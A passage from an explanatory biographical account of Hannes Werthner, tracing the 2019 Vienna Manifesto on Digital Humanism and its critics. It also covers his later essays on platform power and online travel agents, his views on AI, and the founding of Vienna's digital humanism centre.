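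The phrase "digital humanism" was in use before the book. Prem (2024) notes in *Principles of digital humanism* that the historian Milad Doueihi wrote of a *humanisme numérique* in 2011, and that Vienna's Museum of Applied Arts used "digital humanism" in an exhibition title in 2017. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund names its own 2019 study, alongside the manifesto, as the starting point of Digital Humanism in Vienna. Werthner and his board were therefore working with an idea that others in the city had already taken up.

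The Faculty of Informatics held the workshop on 4 and 5 April 2019, with support from the fund and the city's department for economic affairs. More than 100 people came from universities, government, industry and civil society. TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism* lists twelve invited speakers and three sessions, on the history and impact of information technology, on AI, ethics and society, and on the issues of a "new world". The disciplines were informatics, political science, law, sociology, history, anthropology, philosophy and economics. Werthner had wanted this mixture, but the university had turned down bridging professorships.

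Hans Akkermans, a professor of business informatics in Amsterdam, suggested a manifesto. Werthner called it an "outcry", addressed to those in power and to computer scientists. The participants discussed a proposal in the workshop's closing session and finished the wording online over the following weeks. The published version is dated May 2019. Werthner compressed these events slightly when he told Reisinger that the text was proposed, discussed and adopted at the workshop.

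An earlier workshop in Vienna, held in June 2014 on the future of research in IT and tourism, had also ended in a manifesto, with Werthner as first author. Three of his twelve co-authors, Julia Neidhardt, Francesco Ricci and Oliviero Stock, also signed the Vienna Manifesto as authors.

### What the manifesto demands

TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) opens with a remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web: "The system is failing". It then criticises, among other things, monopolies on the web, extremism spread through social media, echo chambers, surveillance and the loss of privacy. Werthner and his co-authors define digital humanism as an approach that describes, analyses and, above all, tries to influence how technology and people affect each other, with universal human rights as the standard. This aim of influencing technology sets it apart from most academic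 study of the subject. Sociologists of technology had examined many of the same problems for decades but, as Prem points out, were often not interested in devising better technologies.

The manifesto then lists eleven principles. According to those on democracy, designers should promote inclusion and make special efforts to counter existing inequalities, and privacy and freedom of speech are essential. The manifesto does not rank these values, although they can conflict. For example, a messaging service that scans private chats for incitement to violence may protect a minority, but it reduces every user's privacy.

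The signatories want laws, based on broad public debate, that ensure accurate predictions, fairness, accountability and transparency in software. They also want regulators to act against technology monopolies, which they believe stifle innovation, and they do not want governments to leave every decision to the market. Fairness is hard to legislate because a legislator would first have to choose between conflicting definitions of it, like those in Werthner's paper on location recommendations.

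The strictest principle is that people must continue to make, and answer for, decisions that could affect human rights, while software may only support their judgement. This goes further than the 2018 report, in which Larus and colleagues noted that machines could assist or replace human decisions and posed some of the hardest cases as questions.

Four principles deal with the people who produce technology and knowledge. Informatics must work with the social sciences and humanities, and universities have a special responsibility as places of critical thought. Researchers should explain themselves to the public and defend the freedom of science. Anyone who builds or runs technological systems should accept that no technology is neutral.

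The manifesto's two principles on education call for curricula that combine engineering with the humanities and social sciences, and for schools to teach informatics and its effects on society as early as possible. The signatories could act on education without waiting for legislation. TU Wien began master's lectures on digital humanism in 2019, and the PhD School had required philosophy of science ten years earlier.

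### The Enlightenment, the Vienna Circle and the name

The manifesto's "quest" is for "enlightenment and humanism". Kant described Enlightenment as people's emergence from self-imposed immaturity, meaning that they should use their own reason instead of relying on an authority. Applied to technology, the idea is that citizens can examine and change the choices engineers and companies make. Software hides many of these choices. For example, a hotel portal may put the rooms that earn it the highest commission at the top of its list, and a guest who sees only the list may not realize that the company chose the order.

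The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists who met in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s to work out what modern science, especially the new physics, meant for human knowledge. It issued its own manifesto in 1929. Werthner and his co-authors adopted its commitment to critical reasoning and to work across disciplines, but not its best-known view of ethics. Rudolf Carnap and other members held that value judgements are neither true nor false, which would be an awkward foundation for a text about universal human rights.

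Digital humanism is easily confused with the digital humanities, which use computers to study culture, for example by comparing the vocabulary of 5,000 novels. A digital humanist might instead ask who decides which novels an online bookshop recommends, and whether readers can find out why. Werthner described digital humanism to Reisinger as "reflective computer science".

### Authors and signatories

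The university's page names 32 authors, though Prem counts 31. Eight of the 32 are from TU Wien. The list includes Edward Lee of Berkeley, Moshe Vardi of Rice University and Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council. Two worked for the fund that had supported the workshop, and one, Mete Sertkan, was Werthner's doctoral student. More than 1,000 people have since signed the manifesto.

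Werthner's name comes first on the *Wiener Manifest für Digitalen Humanismus* (2019), and the editors of the Austrian journal *medienimpulse*, who reprinted it in 2026, credit a collective of authors "led by" him. It is impossible to tell how many of the sentences are his, because so many people finished the text together online. The name already existed, and the form was Akkermans's idea. Werthner's main contribution was convening the group, as he had convened the first ENTER conference in 1994, and as dean he could draw on his faculty to do so.

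### Criticism and replies

The most practical complaint about digital humanism is that it is too general to guide anyone. Prem, who took part in the movement, concedes that developers cannot yet use it directly as a guideline for building systems, and that it has offered few technical alternatives. In its defence, he argues that the problems are connected. Cheap hardware made platforms possible, platforms collected data, and the data let companies predict behaviour, which made them powerful. Working on privacy alone therefore leaves most of these causes in place.

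That is a good reason for a broad programme, but it does not make the principles easier to apply. The rule on human decisions, for example, is hard to apply to news feeds. The order of items in a feed can affect people's freedom to inform themselves, but no staff could arrange millions of feeds by hand. A strict reading of the rule would forbid most recommender systems, which were Werthner's field for many years. Under a looser reading, it might be enough for a clerk to approve whatever the computer proposes. The manifesto does not specify how strictly the rule should be read.

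The philosophers Buongiorno and Chiaramonte object to the manifesto's humanism itself in *Do we really need a “Digital Humanism”?* (2024). They argue that the manifesto treats humanity as uniform and its values as universal, although post-colonial and feminist writers have long asked whose values these are. They also object that it places people above machines and, implicitly, above the rest of nature. They think people should aim to coexist with machines rather than control them, because machines in use develop in ways their makers did not intend. Werthner and his fellow editors had already addressed part of this criticism in a 2022 collection, where they wrote that digital humanism "certainly has no supremacy or colonial mission" and criticised colonial tendencies in existing technology. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte were not satisfied, because the editors still wanted humans at the centre.

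Prem replies that digital humanists want technology to respect cultural differences and increasingly discuss the environmental harm it causes. This describes the later debate fairly, but it is a weaker defence of the manifesto, which mentions ecology once in passing and in none of its eleven principles. On control, the critics acknowledge that their alternative, which puts people and machines on the same level, makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for the damage.

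Buongiorno and Chiaramonte also found a disagreement among the manifesto's authors. Lee, the second-listed author, later argued that technology and society evolve together in ways too complex for engineers to direct, and that more privacy rules could even do harm. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte read this as a case for deregulation, contrary to the manifesto's demand for effective laws. Prem reads Lee more mildly, noting that Lee compares technology to the natural environment, which people shape through farming and animal breeding without fully controlling it. Prem's reading seems better, since regulation requires only some influence over technology.

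The manifesto itself contains a related tension. It describes a "co-evolution" of technology and humankind, then insists that people must shape technologies "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans". If the two co-evolve, technologies will also shape humans, so the demand is impossible to meet as worded. Pezzano (2024), in *Are we done with (Wordy) manifestos?*, argues that printed books made the older humanism possible, so digital media may produce a new one. He says humanists should study how digital media affect human thinking as well as trying to humanise the media. Coeckelbergh (2024), a philosopher of technology, also wants a digital humanism that is more critical, more political and less centred on the human.

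Werthner himself has made a simpler criticism, telling Reisinger that he and his colleagues knew they were "mostly preaching to the choir". The manifesto's thousand signatures are consistent with this, because people generally sign what they already believe. Companies are harder to persuade. Their involvement had only just started in 2024, according to Prem, and they were more willing to adopt user-friendly design than to accept limits on their own power.

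## After the deanship: Werthner on platforms, tourism and AI, 2020 to 2026

After his deanship, Werthner wrote two essays explaining how technology companies had gained that power. *From absolute nonsense to the world’s operating system* (Werthner, 2021) deals with platforms in general, and *A digital humanism view on e-tourism* (Werthner, 2022) applies the argument to travel. He presented the tourism essay as an opinion piece and hoped people would argue about it.

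### From free information to a few platforms

The argument starts with the early internet, whose enthusiasts wanted information to be free. Werthner follows Moshe Vardi, another author of the manifesto, who called his version "How the Hippies Destroyed the Internet". People put so much free material online that readers needed search engines to find anything, but nobody had a way to pay for it all. Advertising solved that problem, as it had for newspapers. Unlike a newspaper, a website can show every reader something different, so companies added personalisation and recommendations, and users got used to following them. Clicks brought in the money, so websites gained from whatever made people click. Werthner believes negative emotions do that best. Advertisers also paid for data about users, who became "users, products and producers at the same time".

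Werthner compares this with the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another animal. The comparison is loose, because reading a web page leaves it intact for the next reader. But attention is limited, so a site that wins more of it with an angry headline leaves less for the others. Free information also did not have to lead to advertising, since Wikipedia gives its articles away and is funded by donations.

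Werthner makes his boldest claim about his own field, writing that what people see, get and do on the web is "essentially defined by the distance measure of a recommender's similarity matrix". Such a matrix is a table of numbers showing how alike any two users or products are, and somebody has to choose the formula for calculating them. Suppose a traveller scores 0.4 on nature and 0.2 on culture, a town beside a national park scores 0.8 and 0.4, and a small spa scores 0.4 and 0.4. Ordinary geometric distance ranks the spa first, because it is 0.20 from the traveller and the town is 0.45 away. A measure that compares only the proportions between scores reverses that order, because the traveller and the town both score twice as high on nature as on culture.

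Still, "defined" is too strong, because people also search by name, ask friends and ignore suggestions. In his group's 2020 study, most participants corrected the travel profiles computed for them, so the formula's influence depends partly on whether the company lets people change the result.

Network effects then left a few companies in control. For example, a portal with 1,000 hotels and 100,000 travellers allows 100 million pairings of a hotel with a traveller, while a rival with half as many of each allows only 25 million. A new hotel reaches twice as many travellers on the larger portal, and every hotel that joins for this reason attracts more travellers, so the rival can lose even if its software is better.

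In October 2020 seven of the world's ten most valuable companies ran platforms, compared with two in 2013. Werthner also cites Michael Cusumano, who compared the 43 largest listed platform companies with 100 large firms in the same businesses over 20 years. The platform companies had half as many employees relative to turnover and made about twice the profit. The sample includes only successful companies, so it does not show that running a platform is usually a good business.

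Governments have trouble controlling these companies partly because they belong to no single industry. A few airline reservation systems dominated their market in the 1960s and 1970s, but established travel companies had built them and they stayed in travel. Amazon, by contrast, sells almost everything, so regulators struggle to define its market and prove that it abuses a monopoly there. Werthner adds that the big platforms know more about citizens than states do and provide services that states cannot match. His example is the pandemic, when technology companies rather than governments decided how European contact-tracing apps would work.

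### Would breaking up the platforms help?

Werthner credits platforms with reducing transaction costs, meaning the time and money people spend finding a partner, agreeing on terms and making sure both sides keep to them. He also calls them drivers of innovation. Yet in both essays he summarises the manifesto as demanding that regulators "break up technology monopolies".

His argument only partly supports this. If a regulator split the larger portal in the example in half, each half would allow 25 million pairings, and half of the original 100 million would disappear unless hotels and travellers joined both. Whichever half got slightly ahead would then grow at the other's expense, for the same reason. Separating lines of business fits his argument better, since he worries about companies that carry their data and market power from one industry into the next. Regulators could also require portals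 to exchange listings, which would keep the benefits of a large network without leaving it to one owner. Werthner himself saw a choice for the EU between building public infrastructure and imposing strict rules, which would be hard to enforce.

In *It Is Simple, It Is Complicated*, Werthner, Julia Neidhardt and Stefan Woltran acknowledge that seemingly simple solutions turn out to be highly complex, and argue that the answers have to be political. TU Wien's plain-language version of the manifesto is more cautious than his summary. Its heading calls for breaking up "unhealthy" monopolies, but the text below it says only that regulators should be ready to act against them.

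### Hotels and their new intermediaries

The part of the argument about network effects explains a good deal about online travel agents. The part about advertising and clicks explains little about them, because they earn most of their money from commissions, as Tiscover partly did.

Werthner takes his figures from HOTREC, the trade association of Europe's hotels and restaurants. Online travel agents' share of European hotel bookings rose from 19.7 per cent in 2013 to 29.2 per cent in 2019. Direct bookings fell from 57.6 to 47 per cent, then recovered very slightly during the pandemic. Three companies held more than 90 per cent of the online agents' business, and Booking.com alone held 71.2 per cent. Destination systems, which were among the first sellers of travel on the web, had 1 to 2 per cent of bookings.

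By these numbers, Booking.com had about a fifth of all European hotel bookings, though hotels still sold more than twice that share directly. The agents' share rose by 9.5 percentage points, while the share of direct bookings fell by 10.6. Shares alone cannot show whether the same guests switched or the agents brought new ones.

Werthner then sets older hopes for e-tourism, some of which he had shared, beside what happened:

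| Hope | Outcome, according to Werthner |
|---|---|
| Hotels and guests will deal with each other directly | Even stronger intermediaries place harder restrictions on hotels |
| Social media will give travellers more power | Companies use the data mainly for forecasts and marketing |
| The sharing economy will let local people take part | New intermediaries exploit local communities, and housing gets worse |
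| Influencers will communicate more honestly | A few make a business of it, mostly through hidden advertising |
| Blockchain will remove central control | Speculation, money laundering and environmental damage |

He gives figures only for the claim about intermediaries. Even for that claim, comparing outcomes with hopes sets a demanding standard. Hotels already depended heavily on tour operators in the early 1990s, and the figures start in 2013, so they cannot show whether hotels depend on intermediaries more now than they did then. The list also leaves out what travellers gained, such as being able to compare a hundred hotels in a few minutes.

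Werthner considers destination systems a fairer way to represent local suppliers, but he accepts that they failed. Hotels have since bought better technology, including channel managers, which are programs that update room availability and prices on several websites at once. They do so individually, with little or no regional coordination. Werthner was surprised that both the industry and researchers seemed to have accepted the dominance of online travel agents. Uber and Airbnb had met more resistance, although he thought these agents mattered more to the structure of the market than either company did.

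### Resilience and small questions

The pandemic gave Werthner another objection to the way companies and engineers design systems. An efficient system has no idle parts, so it lacks the spare capacity that a resilient system needs to keep working when a part fails. He told Reisinger that the internet's architecture is not particularly efficient but that its designers had made it fault-tolerant by decentralising it.

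A hotel that sells all its rooms through one portal has one contract and one calendar to manage. If the portal fails on 5 per cent of days, the hotel cannot sell online on those days. If it adds a second channel that fails just as often but independently, both are down on 0.25 per cent of days (0.05 × 0.05), but the hotel pays for the second channel all year. The benefit shrinks if both channels rely on the same software supplier, because one fault can stop both. Werthner cited a real case to Wiesinger, apparently in July 2024, saying that one company's faulty update three days earlier had shown how everything is connected.

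His economic argument concerns the first welfare theorem, according to which free markets produce efficient results under assumptions that include perfect competition, perfect information and no costs to outsiders. Werthner points out that these assumptions normally fail and concludes that governments must intervene. The failures do show that markets cannot guarantee good results, but a particular intervention might still make things worse. An economist could also reply that a buffer worth more than it costs is itself efficient. Werthner's criticism of short-term efficiency is stronger, since a manager who cuts spare staff looks good until the next crisis.

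During the pandemic, many people called for a more sustainable tourism industry, but by 2022 Werthner saw business continuing as usual. He thought researchers were little better prepared for the ecological crisis. He cites a literature survey by Molina-Collado and colleagues, in which the most discussed topics included customer satisfaction, business performance and self-service technology. In his view, e-tourism research had moved from market structures to "micro" issues just as technology companies were moving from individual users to control of whole markets. He wanted more work on biased tourism data, who owns the data, and which uses of AI could cause harm.

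The criticism applies to some of his own group's work, which also addresses small questions, such as whether ranking three holiday photographs improves a traveller's profile. Werthner said he was writing with some self-criticism. But small studies can lead to large questions, and his work on location recommendations required defining what a fair system would be.

### Views on AI

In 2021 Werthner expected programs that learn from data to merge with older methods based on logical rules, which would add meaning and explanations. But he was "skeptical with respect to strong AI", a term that usually means a machine with general intelligence like a person's, and sometimes a machine with a mind. He did not say which of these he doubted, or why.

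By 2024 he was giving AI much more attention. He told Wiesinger that it was "the next tipping point" for computing. He was troubled that a program from Google DeepMind could forecast the weather better than scientists' models without having a model of its own. He said that science is about building models that help people understand the world, and he did not know what scientists should do now. Such programs are less independent of scientists' models than he suggested, since they learn from weather records that physical models helped to reconstruct.

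He took up the same problem in a keynote in Vienna on 21 November 2025. In his abstract in EasyChair's *DIGHUM-RES25* (2025), he wrote that AI was already solving problems at doctoral level. If his scepticism in 2021 was about what machines would be able to do, it now looks mistaken, though this does not settle whether machines can have minds.

In the abstract, Werthner also mentioned SAT, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, which is to decide whether some combination of yes and no answers can satisfy a list of conditions. Checking whether two rules in a decision table can apply to the same case, as in his master's thesis, is a small version of this problem. He reported that AI had produced better results than the human-made programs that won the field's competitions. He argued that computer science had valued correctness, certainty and proof, and that uncertain statements based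 on probability were now replacing them.

SAT is an awkward example for that claim. A program may find a combination by guesswork, but anyone can then check it against each condition. If the program reports that no combination exists, it can supply a proof for another program to verify. Werthner's worry applies better to medical advice or a summary of a law, which can't be checked as exactly. He has since turned the talk into a paper, which TU Wien's *Digital Humanism Initiative* lists as a January 2026 preprint.

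The lack of exact checks is one reason he keeps asking for explanations. He told Wiesinger that AI systems do not explain how they reach their results, and he thought Austrian researchers could help because they are strong in both logic and machine learning. In tourism he complained of an "uncritical uptake" of AI, with very little discussion of neural networks as black boxes. He also repeated the manifesto's rule that people must make decisions that could affect human rights. The examples in the plain-language manifesto are policing, welfare, hiring and healthcare. They support a narrow reading of the rule, under which software could go on ranking hotels but could not reject a job applicant on its own.

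Werthner has consistently rejected the idea that technology develops by itself. "There is no technological or economic determinism", he told Wiesinger. Yet both essays end with the statement that IT "will not stop, nor will the changes it induces". The two positions are compatible if change is certain but its direction is open. To support his case against determinism, he cited the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that companies could have used computers to help workers instead of replacing them. He feared that policymakers did not realise they had a choice, so that business interests determined the direction of change, which was then presented to the public as automatic.

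Werthner brings these views together in a book for general readers, which he wrote alone. The Viennese publisher Picus brought out the German original in February 2025, according to CAIML's *New Books on Digital Humanism*. Springer's English edition is *Digital Humanism: On Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence*, which the bookseller Thalia dates to 1 June 2025. The first full chapter after the introduction covers AI, with sections on whether it resembles a person and whether people ask too much of machines. In one of the publisher's endorsements, George Metakides of the Digital Enlightenment Forum quotes Werthner as saying that people should not do hard work for a minimum wage "while robots write poems and paint". Helga Nowotny and Edward Lee also endorse the book warmly, but both co-wrote the manifesto, so their praise is weak evidence of how outsiders see the book.

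### Lectures, books and a centre in Vienna

Werthner also continued to organise events. In May 2020 the digital humanism group held an online workshop on informatics and Covid-19, then began a series of online lectures nearly every second Tuesday. The series had included 16 talks and panels by the time of Werthner's 2021 essay and more than 30 by the autumn of 2022. It was still running in 2025, when CAIML announced a lecture by Hans Akkermans, who had suggested the manifesto.

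Most of the books were joint work. Werthner edited *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022) with Erich Prem, Edward Lee and Carlo Ghezzi. By Werthner's count, it had been downloaded more than 190,000 times by October 2022. In the same year he also edited a roadmap for research, innovation and education with Prem, who was first editor, Lynda Hardman and Paul Timmers. The roadmap treats the trade-off between efficiency and resilience as a major issue. The university textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism* followed in December 2023. Werthner was one of its editors and wrote a chapter on what needs to be done.

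*Digitalisierung und wir* (Eichinger, Knees and Werthner, 2024) is a book for upper secondary schools and adult education that covers AI, privacy and the history of data processing, with practical exercises. It responds directly to one of the manifesto's demands, that schools teach such subjects early. It may also reach readers who don't already agree with the manifesto.

According to CAIML's biography, Werthner curates a digital humanism fellowship programme at the Institute for Human Sciences (IWM), a Viennese centre for advanced study. In November 2024, the institute also hosted a two-day workshop on whether computer science was moving from logic to probability, the subject of his keynote a year later. IWM's *A Paradigm Shift in Computer Science?* lists him as moderator of the panel on the history of AI. Other participants included Vardi, Nowotny and Gerti Kappel.

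Younger colleagues have taken over much of the work. The November 2025 meeting where Werthner gave his keynote was the first research conference on digital humanism, and its organisers accepted 42 of 98 submitted papers. Werthner did not edit the proceedings, whose editors included Woltran and Ludger Hagedorn of the IWM. Prem led a larger public conference in June 2026. He also coordinates an EU project for companies as well as researchers and politicians, according to APA-OTS's *Digitaler Humanismus gibt Orientierung für Europas digitale Zukunft* (2026).

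At that conference the City of Vienna, the science ministry and four universities announced the Center for Digital Humanism Vienna. Its designated director is Peter Knees, a professor of informatics at TU Wien and one of Werthner's co-editors on the schoolbook. Werthner's name does not appear in the city's press release, APA-OTS's *Neues Center for Digital Humanism Vienna stärkt Wien als internationale Hauptstadt* (2026). He had reported the city's plan for an institute for digital humanism in his 2021 essay, about five years before the announcement. Researchers will stay at their own universities, while the centre will coordinate joint projects, advise politicians and officials, and run fellowships.
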